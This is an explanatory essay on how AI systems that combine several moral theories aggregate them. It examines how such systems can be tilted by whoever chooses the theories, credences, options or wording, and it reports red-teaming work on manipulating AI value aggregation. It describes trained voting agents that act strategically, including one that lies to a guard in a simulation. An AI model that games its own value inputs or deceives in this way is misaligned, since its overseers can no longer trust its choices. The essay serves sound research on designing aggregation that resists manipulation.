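# Manipulating AI systems that combine several moral theories

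## How a machine can combine moral theories, and where the result can be tilted

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. A government may know exactly what a carbon tax will cost people alive today and how much harm it will spare people born later, and still not know how to weigh one group against the other. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue, roughly, that someone in that position should hold each rival moral view with some degree of belief and choose in light of all of them, much as a careful person treats rival forecasts.

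Designers of artificial agents face the same problem, and a machine needs a definite procedure for handling it. Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, argued against building a single moral theory into machines and proposed making them "fundamentally uncertain about morality". Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, summarise the two reasons behind the proposal. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on a machine that embodies one camp's view, and when many theories compete, any one of them is statistically unlikely to be right. Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which 32% supported consequentialism (judge acts by their results), 31% deontology (judge them by rules and duties) and 37% virtue ethics (judge them by the character they express).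 Whichever of the three a designer picked, most of the philosophers surveyed would support a different one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, add the practical reason that weighing several theories can curb the extreme behaviour that follows from commitment to one.

A machine that combines moral theories turns several verdicts into one choice, much as an election does. Voters and chairs can tilt elections in many ways, some of which may also work on the machine. Very little published work addresses this directly, because most writing on combining moral theories takes the inputs as given.

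### The basic terms

The option set is the list of actions open to the decision-maker, who must take exactly one. A moral theory is a view that ranks or scores those options by how right or good they are. It can be a complete system, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. MacAskill and colleagues also count a view on a single contested question, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Credence is the degree of belief in a theory, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the credences of all the theories under consideration add up to 1.

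Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option, and theories differ in how much information they give about it. Some only rank options. Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but gives no way to tell whether the gap between murder and lying is wider than the one between lying and failing to help. Numbers assigned to such a ranking show only the order, so any strictly increasing function of them would work equally well. Other theories give scores in which the size of a gap has meaning, but the unit is still arbitrary. If CW is a theory's scoring function, then k × CW + c represents the same theory for any positive number k and any number c. A score of 10 under one theory therefore need not mean the same amount as a score of 10 under another. People disagree about whether a common unit exists.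 MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories often make sense, while the philosopher Edward Gracely called the attempt "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" in 1996.

An aggregation rule turns the theories' verdicts and the credences into one choice. The rules differ in how much information they use, and a case from MacAskill and colleagues shows how those that need only rankings differ from one another.

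### A judge with three theories

Julia is a judge in a murder trial, and she is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent. A crowd outside will riot if she acquits him, and several people will die. She can find him guilty (A), call for a retrial (B) or find him innocent (C). A retrial would clear Smith later, when a riot is much less likely. She divides her credence among three moral theories.

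| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of utilitarianism | 35% | A, B, C |
| A variant of common-sense morality | 34% | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory | 31% | C, B, A |

My Favourite Theory follows the theory with the highest credence, which here is the utilitarian variant, so it picks A. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be permissible, meaning that the theory in question ranks nothing above it. A has a 35% chance of being permissible, B 34% and C 31%, so this rule also picks A. The two rules can give different answers when several theories share a favourite. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a diner who has 40% credence in a view that permits only the pork pie, and credences of 30% and 20% in two views that both permit the linguine with clams. My Favourite Theory picks the pie and My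 Favourite Option picks the linguine.

In the judge's case, both rules lead Julia to convict a man she believes innocent, although she gives 65% credence to theories that rank that verdict last. MacAskill and colleagues think this is wrong, because B is almost as likely as A to be the right act and Julia is certain that B is at least second best. A rule that looks only at each theory's top choice ignores that information.

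When the options are compared two at a time, B beats A by 65% to 35% of credence and beats C by 69% to 31%. Voting theorists call an option that beats every rival one-on-one a Condorcet winner. There isn't always one, because pairwise majorities can form a cycle in which every option loses to another. Rules built on this idea need another way to choose in such cases.

The Borda rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician of the eighteenth century. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks below it, and the credences weight the points. With three options, a theory's favourite earns 2 points, its runner-up 1 and its last choice 0:

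- A: 0.35 × 2 = 0.70
- B: 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34
- C: 0.34 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 0.96

B wins by a wide margin. The definition in MacAskill and colleagues also subtracts a point for every option ranked above the one being scored, which matters only when a theory ranks two options as equal. They recommend the Borda rule when all the theories give only rankings.

Two further procedures work with rankings but involve chance or bargaining. A random dictator procedure draws one theory by lot, with a probability equal to its credence, and follows that theory alone. Under it, Julia would convict with probability 0.35, order a retrial with probability 0.34 and acquit with probability 0.31. In a moral parliament, each theory gets imagined delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what to do. Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as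 if a lottery weighted by votes would decide the outcome, which gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions. The option with the most votes is then chosen.

### Rules that need scores

Ecoffet and Lehman give a case in which the theories supply numbers. A runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. An agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley and harms him alone; it can flip a switch that sends the trolley towards two other people; or it can do nothing. Utilitarianism here counts everyone who comes to harm. Deontology counts only harm that the agent causes, and weighs pushing more heavily than switching. Ecoffet and Lehman let the size of the group vary. With five people on the track, the scores are these:

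| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

A machine might have credences of 0.55 in utilitarianism and 0.45 in deontology. These figures and the sums that follow from them are illustrative and not part of the published experiment.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness means weighting each theory's scores by credence, adding them on a common scale and choosing the option with the highest total. Pushing scores 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−4) = −2.35, switching scores −1.55 and doing nothing scores −2.75, so the agent flips the switch. If every deontological score is multiplied by ten, the totals become −18.55, −5.60 and −2.75, and the agent does nothing, even though the theory itself has not changed if its unit is arbitrary. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on a simpler trolley problem with two versions of deontology that differed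 by the same factor of ten, and the choice of version strongly affected what the agents did. In the extreme case, called fanaticism, a theory with tiny credence dominates the result because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone who barely believes it might still find that it governs most of their decisions.

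Variance voting removes the arbitrary unit by rescaling each theory's scores to equal variance before the credence-weighted sum. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The rescaling subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the trolley case, both theories have a standard deviation of about 1.70. For pushing, switching and doing nothing, utilitarianism's scores become 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, deontology's become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98, and the weighted totals are −0.08, 0.39 and −0.31. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the change cancels out.

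The argument for using variance rather than, say, the gap between a theory's highest and lowest scores is that equally credible theories should have an equal say. A theory that scores all options alike has no influence on the choice, so MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's influence, for a given credence, by how far its scores are from being all the same. This distance equals the standard deviation, so setting all the standard deviations equal gives equally credible theories the same influence.

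Ecoffet and Lehman introduced Nash voting, which trains one software agent for each theory. At every step, each agent casts a vote of any size for or against every available action. The system weights the votes by credence and carries out the action with the highest total. Each vote uses up budget equal to its size, and each agent's budget is limited and must last the whole episode. If the episode contains only one decision, an agent gains nothing by saving votes. The utilitarian agent therefore spends its whole budget on pushing, for a weighted vote of 0.55, and the deontological agent has only 0.45 to oppose it. Pushing wins, although switching is the obvious middle course. In Ecoffet and Lehman's training runs, Nash voting likewise never produced the compromise, apart from minor artefacts. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row under a single budget, the agents did save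 votes in the first if its stakes were low.

| Rule | Scores as given | Deontology × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Switch | Do nothing |
| Variance voting | Switch | Switch |
| Nash voting | Push | Push |

### Dishonest ballots and control

One way to interfere with an election is strategic voting, which means reporting a false preference to get a better result. Suppose that 100 people vote on Julia's three options, that 35, 34 and 31 of them hold the three rankings in her table, and that the option with the most first-place votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins. The 31 who like C best and A least can do better by pretending that B is their favourite. B then wins by 65 votes to 35, and they get their second choice instead of their last. Most voting rules can be manipulated in this way, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives the precise result.

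Control means changing the outcome by changing the voters, the candidates or the procedure, while the ballots stay honest. With the same 100 voters and pairwise majority as the rule, B beats both rivals. Someone who wants A to win can bring in 31 new voters who share the ranking A, B, C, and A then beats each of the others by 66 votes to 65. Someone who wants C can keep B off the ballot, because C beats A by 65 to 35. A chair who can choose the method can make A win by counting first places, or B win by counting Borda points.

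It is debatable whether strategic voting has a counterpart among moral theories, since a theory has no private preferences to misreport. Control avoids this problem because it requires only a person with access to the rule's inputs.

### The inputs an outsider could touch

Someone first has to choose which theories to include. Ecoffet and Lehman worked mostly with two theories and Takeshita and colleagues with three. Leaving a theory out can matter as much as adding one. Removing the deontological theory from Julia's list and scaling up the other two credences makes A beat B by 35 parts to 34 in a direct comparison that B used to win easily. The Borda rule still picks B.

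Changing the credences can change the result even if the list stays the same. In Julia's case, moving one percentage point from the utilitarian variant to common-sense morality switches both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option from A to B. Under pairwise majorities, B wins until another theory passes 50%, which requires moving more than 15 points to the utilitarian variant. Under the Borda rule, more than 19 points have to move before C replaces B as the winner. These margins are specific to this case, but they show how much the rules can differ in their sensitivity to changes in credence.

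The system also needs credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking from the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. They trained their agents under a wide range of credences and supplied the current values as part of the agent's input, so that a designer could revise them later without retraining. But anyone else able to alter those values could change the agent's conduct just as quickly. Takeshita and colleagues used equal credences in their experiments, based on the survey of philosophers.

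The scores a trained system gives an act under each moral theory depend on many people's choices, though they look like the most technical input. Takeshita and colleagues fine-tuned a language model separately for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The utilitarian model outputs a score directly. For deontology, they used the probability that an act is permissible. For virtue ethics, the model chose the character trait that best fits the act from 695 terms, and the score was the positive or negative sentiment that a separate dictionary assigns to that term. The training examples came from crowdworkers with no special knowledge of ethics, who in the utilitarian part judged only the wellbeing of the person in the sentence, not that of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not match the theories perfectly. These distortions were unintentional,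 but someone who wanted to tilt the scores could do so at the same steps.

Under some rules, whoever writes the list of options can influence the result, even though a theory can always rank a bad option last. A Borda score depends on how many options rank below the one being scored, so even a near-copy of an existing option adds points to whatever ranks above it. Variance also depends on the list, because it measures the spread of all the scores. Bogosian proposed measuring that spread over a general set of representative actions instead of the available options. Takeshita and colleagues judged such a set too difficult to choose and used the available options, so whoever writes the list can still affect the variance.

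The agenda is the order and grouping in which options are put to a decision. Newberry and Ord point out that one could convene a moral parliament for a single dinner, for a general policy on dinners, or just once to cover every choice in a lifetime. Broad decisions leave more room for compromise, but narrow ones are far easier to work out. They recommend using common sense to choose both the scale and the motions, which is sensible advice for a person reasoning alone but offers less protection when someone else writes the agenda. Under Nash voting, the order matters for another reason, because votes used on an early decision are not available for later ones.

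### From voting theory to trained agents

Sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Catholic theologians wrote at length on how to act when moral authorities disagree, but modern philosophers took up the subject only in the 1970s, and in 1996 Gracely still recommended acting on the most likely theory. Newberry and Ord trace the idea of a moral parliament to Nick Bostrom in 2006, and the analogy between moral uncertainty and social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, to William MacAskill in 2010. MacAskill and colleagues develop the analogy by replacing individuals with theories and individual utility with choiceworthiness. They note two differences from social choice. First, theories do not count equally, which weighted voting can handle. Second, a single decision may involve some theories that only rank options and others that score them, whereas social choice theorists generally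 assume the same kind of information from everyone.

Bogosian applied the analogy to machines, in what Ecoffet and Lehman describe as the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI. The framework merges the theories whose scores share a common scale, gives Borda scores to theories that only rank options, divides every theory's scores by their standard deviation, and adds them up weighted by credence. The paper included no experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman described the first trained agents in a 2020 preprint, published in 2021. Each training run lasted 10 million steps, in small grids with a trolley, a switch and a few bystanders.

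Later work has turned to human data and language. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) assumes that a few classes, each with its own moral preferences, can represent a society's moral variety, and uses a statistical model to capture them. Takeshita and colleagues then applied expected choiceworthiness to the outputs of their three language models, and report that the combined verdicts agreed to some extent with common-sense morality.

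## The view that moral theories cannot vote strategically

Voters sometimes gain by misrepresenting preferences that other people cannot inspect. A moral theory has no will and nothing to gain from misreporting how it ranks the options, and anyone who understands the theory can work out that ranking. This is the strongest reason to think that manipulation is a smaller problem for AI systems that combine moral theories than for electorates, though how reassuring it is depends on the aggregation rule.

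### The theorem and the voters it describes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the central result on strategic voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. It covers every procedure that picks a single winner from voters' rankings of the alternatives without using chance. As Gibbard (1977) states it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, any such procedure is open to manipulation, has a dictator who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, or allows no more than two outcomes.

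A rule with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator is therefore open to manipulation. This means that, for at least one possible set of ballots, some voter does better by misrepresenting their preferences than by stating them truthfully. The theorem does not show how often such cases arise, and it does not cover rules that use chance, such as random dictator.

The theorem applies to the Borda rule, and a variation on Julia's case shows how a false ballot can work. Suppose, for illustration, that she has 30% credence in the utilitarian variant (which ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal), 30% in common-sense morality (retrial, acquittal, conviction) and 40% in the deontological theory (acquittal, retrial, conviction). The second column of the table shows what happens if the deontological ballot falsely puts conviction above a retrial.

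| Option | Borda score, true rankings | Borda score, false deontological ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Convict (A) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Retrial (B) | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Acquit (C) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If 40 voters out of 100 held the deontological ranking, they could get the acquittal they want by pretending that they would rather convict an innocent man than try him again. Julia's theory cannot misreport its ranking like this. She knows that it ranks a wrongful conviction last, because that is part of what the theory claims. If she filled in a ballot that ranked conviction second, she would be describing the theory wrongly, and she would correct the ballot.

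The same point follows from Gibbard's definition of manipulation, which requires a voter to declare a ranking that differs from the one the voter really holds. If the procedure works out each ballot from the theory itself, the two rankings are always the same. The theorem is still true of the Borda rule, but there is no voter who could misreport a ranking.

MacAskill and colleagues rely on this view when they defend the Borda rule. Its main rivals always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and voting theorists often favour them because they leave voters few opportunities to gain by lying. MacAskill and colleagues give this advantage no weight, because the decision-maker already knows which theories she has credence in and how each judges the options. They reject the rival rules because, under those rules, raising the credence of a theory can make the result worse by that theory's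 own standards.

Newberry and Ord make the same assumption about other rules. They treat My Favourite Option as approval voting, in which voters may back as many options as they like, and maximising expected choiceworthiness as range voting, in which voters score every option and the highest total wins. In both cases they ban strategic voting and deals. A designer, unlike a real electorate, can enforce this ban because the designer fills in the ballots.

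### Delegates who do not know the rules

The designer can also decide what the voters believe. Newberry and Ord do this in their version of the moral parliament, where each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. They believe a lottery will decide each motion, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

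The lottery is meant to make the delegates bargain. Under plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, a group with more than half of the delegates can ignore everyone else. Under a lottery, every vote for an option that the group dislikes makes that option more likely, so the group has a reason to bargain with even small minorities. The drawback is that the lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by counting the votes by plurality while the delegates still believe that a lottery will be held. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but here the designer is "free to stipulate their ignorance". In a footnote, they add that they could set aside the incentive to misrepresent preferences in a similar way, and they cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

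In the trolley case with five people on the track, the outcome depends on the delegates not knowing that plurality decides, although Newberry and Ord do not discuss this. Suppose that 55 delegates represent utilitarianism and 45 deontology. Without a deal, they expect a 55% chance of pushing the large man and a 45% chance of doing nothing. By utilitarian scores, this lottery is worth 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−5) = −2.80, and flipping the switch is worth −2. By deontological scores, the lottery is worth −2.20 and the switch −1. Both groups do better by voting for the switch, which then wins unanimously. If the 55 utilitarian delegates knew that plurality would decide, they would vote to push the man, and they would win.

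In a more lopsided parliament, the delegates' false belief can lead to concessions that have no effect. If 90 delegates are utilitarian, the lottery is worth −1.40 to them. They would give up some votes for pushing if the other 10 stopped voting for doing nothing, but any deal they would accept leaves at least 60 votes for pushing. Pushing still wins the plurality count, so the minority gains nothing from the deal.

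Newberry and Ord also apply their parliament to the diner choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. They expect the delegates to settle on the curry because no group strongly objects to it, but they acknowledge that the example has too little structure for a formal answer. A machine would need a procedure for working out the bargain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, supply one that needs no delegates. They treat the idea of theories bargaining as a metaphor, and calculate the outcome from the scores with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, the rule selects the option that maximises

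(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is a theory's score for the option, p is the credence in the theory, and d is its score for the disagreement point, meaning whatever happens if the parties fail to agree. An option qualifies only if neither theory scores it below the disagreement point.

If the disagreement point in the trolley case combines the worst score under each theory (−5 and −4), switching gives 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. Pushing and doing nothing each give 0, because each is one theory's worst option. The rule therefore picks the compromise without any deception. It also gives the same answer whatever unit each theory uses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between options, but these do not change the result here.

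The bargaining approach is weakest in its disagreement point, for which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obviously correct choice. They list doing nothing as one possibility. In the trolley case that would settle the matter immediately, because doing nothing is already the best option by deontological scores, so no other choice could improve on it for both theories. In their 2019 draft they tentatively ranked the bargaining approach below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the version published in 2024 they call it an open question which is better. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) examines a related proposal in which agents representing the theories receive shares of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to credence and then bargain.

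### Agents that vote tactically

Nash voting, by contrast, does create voters with something to gain. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Each agent was a neural network whose reward was its theory's scores. It voted on whether to move up, down, left or right on a grid.

A trolley moves along the grid towards a fork. If the machine is standing on the switch when the trolley arrives, the trolley turns onto a side track. The number of people on the main track, X, varied from 1 to 10 between episodes. The networks received the layout, X, the credences and their remaining budgets. After training, Ecoffet and Lehman tested each system on every combination of 300 credence splits and 300 values of X.

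The classic version has one person on the side track. The double version has two people there and adds a large man whom the machine can push into the trolley's path. In another version, a guard protects the man, and the machine must lie to the guard before it can push him.

| | Classic: switch | Classic: do nothing | Double: push | Double: switch | Double: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −1 | −2 | −X |
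| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | | | −1 | −4 | 0 |

In the classic version, the case for switching gets stronger as X, the number of people on the main track, rises. If the theories' scores are weighted by credence and added without rescaling, switching is better whenever the credence in utilitarianism is above 1/X, which is 50% for two people and 10% for ten. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always prevailed, whatever the value of X. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. An agent that spends its whole budget on a single decision votes equally heavily whether it has a slight preference or wants to prevent a disaster. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to X in the episodes with two trolley problems, where the agents voted on the first without knowing the value of X in the second.

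The same all-or-nothing voting kept the machine from compromising in the double version. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the agents voted this way partly because their opponents were too predictable. To test this, they randomly assigned each agent one of three theories during training: utilitarianism, deontology or an altered deontology that treats switching as worse than pushing. They included the third to make an opponent's theory uncertain, not as a serious moral view. When a utilitarian agent met a deontological one in testing, the machine sometimes chose to switch. An agent that cannot predict its opponent's votes is less able to counter them exactly. The setup resembles the ignorance that Newberry and Ord stipulate for their delegates, but it restored only some of the compromise.

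Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once, and the training was often unstable. Where the results kept shifting, they showed the stage of training they judged most representative of the equilibrium. When they gave the agents two double trolley problems in a row, the outcome never settled, and they do not know whether a stable equilibrium exists. They also tried making the cost of a vote equal to its square, and the machine sometimes switched in the double version. But it also sometimes lied to the guard without going on to push the man, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. They therefore attribute the apparent compromise to unstable training.

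They also raise a concern that they did not test. An agent might steer the machine into situations with high stakes for its rival, so that the rival uses up its budget and has no votes left later. That would be strategic behaviour even if no agent cast a false ballot. The theories have no will in this setup, but the designer has trained agents to win on their behalf.

### What happens when the votes must be honest

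Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy is to force the votes to represent the theories' preferences. The unit and zero point of a theory's scores are arbitrary, so an honest vote on an option has the form (Q − β)/α, where Q is the theory's score for that option. The agent may choose only the shift β and the scale α, and the cost of each vote is its square.

The shift cannot affect which option wins, because it changes a theory's votes on all the options equally. The agent therefore picks the shift that uses the least of its budget, which is the theory's mean score. It then makes α as small as the budget allows, to get the largest possible votes. With a suitable budget, α equals the square root of the average variance of the scores across the situations in the episode, which gives variance voting. The proof assumes that the votes do not affect which situations come up.

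In the experiments, variance voting chose the switch in the double version when the credences were fairly similar, and did so more often as the stakes rose. It was also sensitive to the stakes in the classic version. A simplified calculation shows roughly how, assuming one choice per episode and a number of people on the main track, X, spread evenly from 1 to 10. The machine flips the switch if the credence in utilitarianism is above about 84% when X is two, and above about 37% when X is ten. The stakes matter here only because the rule averages the variance over many values of X. If it used the variance of a single case, two options would always score +1 and −1 under each theory, however large the gap between them.

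Even when theories vote honestly, a designer has to estimate their preferences correctly. Ecoffet and Lehman tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a move's value as if the best available move will follow. In the version with the guard, this gave lying too high a value for utilitarianism, because Q-learning calculated the value as if the machine would then push the man. The deontological votes often prevented the push at the next step, so the lie achieved nothing. The inflated vote looked like deliberate exaggeration, but it came from a faulty estimate. The problem went away, apart from rare training errors, when Ecoffet and Lehman estimated each move's value under the policy that the machine actually follows.

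### Work since 2021

Later researchers have found ways to combine the theories without making them compete. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm for planning sequences of actions that several moral theories may judge differently. It uses hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure for evaluating a decision by how it would look in hindsight. They tested it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

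Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, combine the theories' scores directly, but let the credences vary with the circumstances and the action. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. Whether the insulin will matter depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has no time to predict reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of the utilitarian judgement about the insulin room, using a factor of 0.1, and leave it unchanged for the patient's room.

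Szabo and Modgil show that many rules, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, violate the weak Pareto principle when credences in the theories can differ between actions. This principle requires the combined verdict to rank one action above another whenever every theory does. Suppose that two theories give action a scores of 10 and 2, and action b scores of 9 and 1. If the credences in the theories are 10% and 90% for a but 50% each for b, the expected score is 2.8 for a and 5.0 for b, so b wins although both theories rank a higher. They regard this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a flaw. No theory's scores have been misreported, but somebody also has to set the contextual factors.

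The view that theories cannot vote strategically therefore holds for rules that take verdicts directly from the theories, such as the Borda rule, variance voting and the Nash bargaining solution. It fails for Nash voting, and it holds for the moral parliament only while the delegates do not know how the votes will count. The view also has no bearing on control, which works even when ballots are honest. In the variation on Julia's case, a false deontological ranking changed the Borda verdict from a retrial to an acquittal. Removing the retrial from her list produces the same acquittal, by 0.70 to 0.30, without changing how any theory ranks the other two options.

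## The view that the danger lies with whoever supplies the inputs

One view is that the main danger comes from a person outside the rule that combines the theories, who selects the theories, sets the credences, writes the options or words the question. In the case of the judge Julia, removing one option from her list changed the outcome from a retrial to an acquittal, and a clerk could do that without understanding any of her three theories.

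Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) sets out a detailed version of this view for a related kind of system, which takes its values from a population of people. Baum uses red teaming, which means looking for ways to abuse a scheme before anyone relies on it.

### A broad definition of manipulation

Baum uses the term "social choice ethics" for any scheme that derives its ethical standard from an aggregate of individuals' values. Writers on AI have proposed several such schemes. In one, called coherent extrapolated volition, a machine works out what people would value if they were as intelligent as the machine. In another, a machine learns values by interacting with people and imitating their ethical conduct.

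Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters the aggregate so that the resulting choice suits the person who acts. Social choice theorists usually reserve the word for strategic voting, and moral philosophers for changing someone else's values by deception, pressure or other devious means. Baum's definition includes both and more. In his opening example, an AI system follows the values of everyone currently alive, and someone who wants it to adopt one ethical framework kills the supporters of all the others. The remaining values are then unanimous, although nobody has misreported a preference and the system has done what its designers asked.

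He sorts manipulations by what they change. Standing is the question of who counts as a member of society, measurement is how the system obtains each member's values, and aggregation is how it combines them. Someone can interfere with these when designers build the system or later, when it is in use. His examples are these:

| | While designers build the system | While the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
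| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell is empty because he treats tampering with the count, for example by hacking, as a change to the design.

The most plausible manipulation at the design stage is subtle. Designers can defensibly count people's present values or the values people would hold after reflection, and they can weigh everyone equally or give more weight to strongly held views. A designer can work out which combination produces the outcome they want, choose it for that reason and defend it with a respectable argument. Baum compares this with authoritarian governments that hold sham elections to look legitimate. An outsider who examined only the finished system could not detect the motive, because an honest designer might have built an identical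 one.

People without authority over a system's design can still manipulate it by hacking it, tricking its designers, or feeding it adversarial input, which is data altered to make a machine-learning system misread it. If the system gives standing to other AI systems, someone could copy the right software onto enough hardware to outvote everybody else, which resembles adding cloned theories to a list.

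### Teaching and honest argument

A natural objection is that the definition covers many things nobody wants to prevent. A lecturer who persuades students to care about animals changes society's values in a direction the lecturer likes, and so does a politician who gives a convincing speech. If both count as manipulation, showing that a system can be manipulated doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

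Baum accepts that the definition is this broad. He says his own paper may change some readers' values, and he calls the effect of ethics teaching and open debate "a feature, not a bug", because people refine their moral views by hearing arguments. He therefore uses "manipulation" neutrally and asks separately whether a given manipulation is good or bad. He suggests that the existing social choice process might settle this, for instance through its laws, or that an independent ethical theory might. A manipulation might also be good because it improves how a system handles standing, measurement or aggregation.

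These tests can give different results for the killings in his opening example. The killings are bad by the first test wherever a society has used a social choice process to outlaw killing. They are neutral by the second if the system gives standing only to the living, since the victims no longer count. In an authoritarian state whose laws come from no such process, they are bad only according to an independent ethical theory.

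This leads to his most important claim, that a standard for telling good manipulation from bad cannot come from aggregated values. The standard affects the aggregate, so deriving it from the aggregate would be circular. Someone who had already tilted the aggregate could expect the resulting standard to permit the tilting.

Baum does not apply the claim to machines that combine moral theories, but Julia's original case shows the same circularity. My Favourite Theory leads to a conviction and the Borda rule to a retrial. Suppose that she uses her theories to choose between the two rules, and that each theory prefers the rule that delivers the verdict it ranks higher. The utilitarian variant then prefers My Favourite Theory, and the other two prefer the Borda rule. If she chooses by My Favourite Theory, the utilitarian variant decides because it has the highest credence, 35%, and My Favourite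 Theory wins. If she chooses by the Borda rule, the Borda rule wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Each rule selects itself, so someone has to choose the first rule on other grounds.

Under the neutral definition, knowing that a change counts as manipulation doesn't help a designer decide whether to block it. For a machine that combines theories, a narrower test might be whether the intervention gives a reason for the change it causes. A sound argument against utilitarianism gives a reason to lower the credence in it, whereas editing the stored number does not. This test is easy to apply when someone edits a number in a file, but much harder when the machine forms its credences by reading, because good arguments and persuasive bad ones both reach it as text.

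### Combining theories and combining people

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three tasks that writers on AI often conflate. (Kevin Baum and Seth Baum are different people.) Moral aggregation combines considerations such as harm, rights and duties into one evaluation. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the ways the world might be and the moral theories that might be right. Social aggregation combines the judgements or preferences of different people.

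Their formula for uncertainty aggregation gives each option a the value

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

where c is a possible context, v is one moral theory's way of scoring options, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that this context holds and this theory is right. The sum runs over every pair of context and theory. When the context is certain, the formula reduces to maximising expected choiceworthiness. Systems that combine moral theories therefore do uncertainty aggregation, and the systems in Seth Baum's paper do social aggregation.

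Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers cannot avoid the first two tasks by polling people. Somebody still has to make moral decisions about who counts as a stakeholder, how to record and weigh what they say, and which procedure to use. This agrees with Seth Baum's earlier work. They add that polling can hide such decisions inside a trained model, where nobody can inspect them.

They also give an example in which the result depends on how someone has described the case. A content moderation system must decide whether to censor a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. Protecting children is a consideration in favour of censoring the post. Giving access to public-domain material and preserving a historical document are considerations in favour of leaving it up. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, censoring scores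 1 and leaving the post up scores 2. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour to be permissible, the system may only leave the post up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, the system may do neither.

If whoever describes the post to the system leaves out the photograph's historical importance, both scores are 1, and the rule that requires two considerations permits neither option. Baum and Slavkovik do not make this change, but the result follows from their scoring. Someone could make the change without access to the theories or the rule.

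Most of Seth Baum's points also apply to AI systems that combine moral theories, if "standing" refers to which theories are included and "measurement" to how the system obtains credences and scores. His warnings about designers apply almost word for word. The equivalent of killing rivals is deleting a theory from a file, which is not murder and requires only access to the file.

His points about changing people's values apply here only where the machine's credences come from people, as in the surveys that Ecoffet and Lehman suggested and Takeshita and colleagues used. A campaign that changed the respondents' minds would change those credences.

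Strategic voting can also return through the credences. Suppose a designer sets them by averaging what respondents report, and half the respondents have 60% credence in utilitarianism while the other half have 30%, with the rest in deontology. The average credence in utilitarianism is 45%, so My Favourite Theory follows deontology. If the first half claim to be certain of utilitarianism, the average rises to 65% and the machine follows utilitarianism instead. Respondents can therefore vote strategically by misreporting their credences, even though the theories cannot misreport their rankings.

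### Election control

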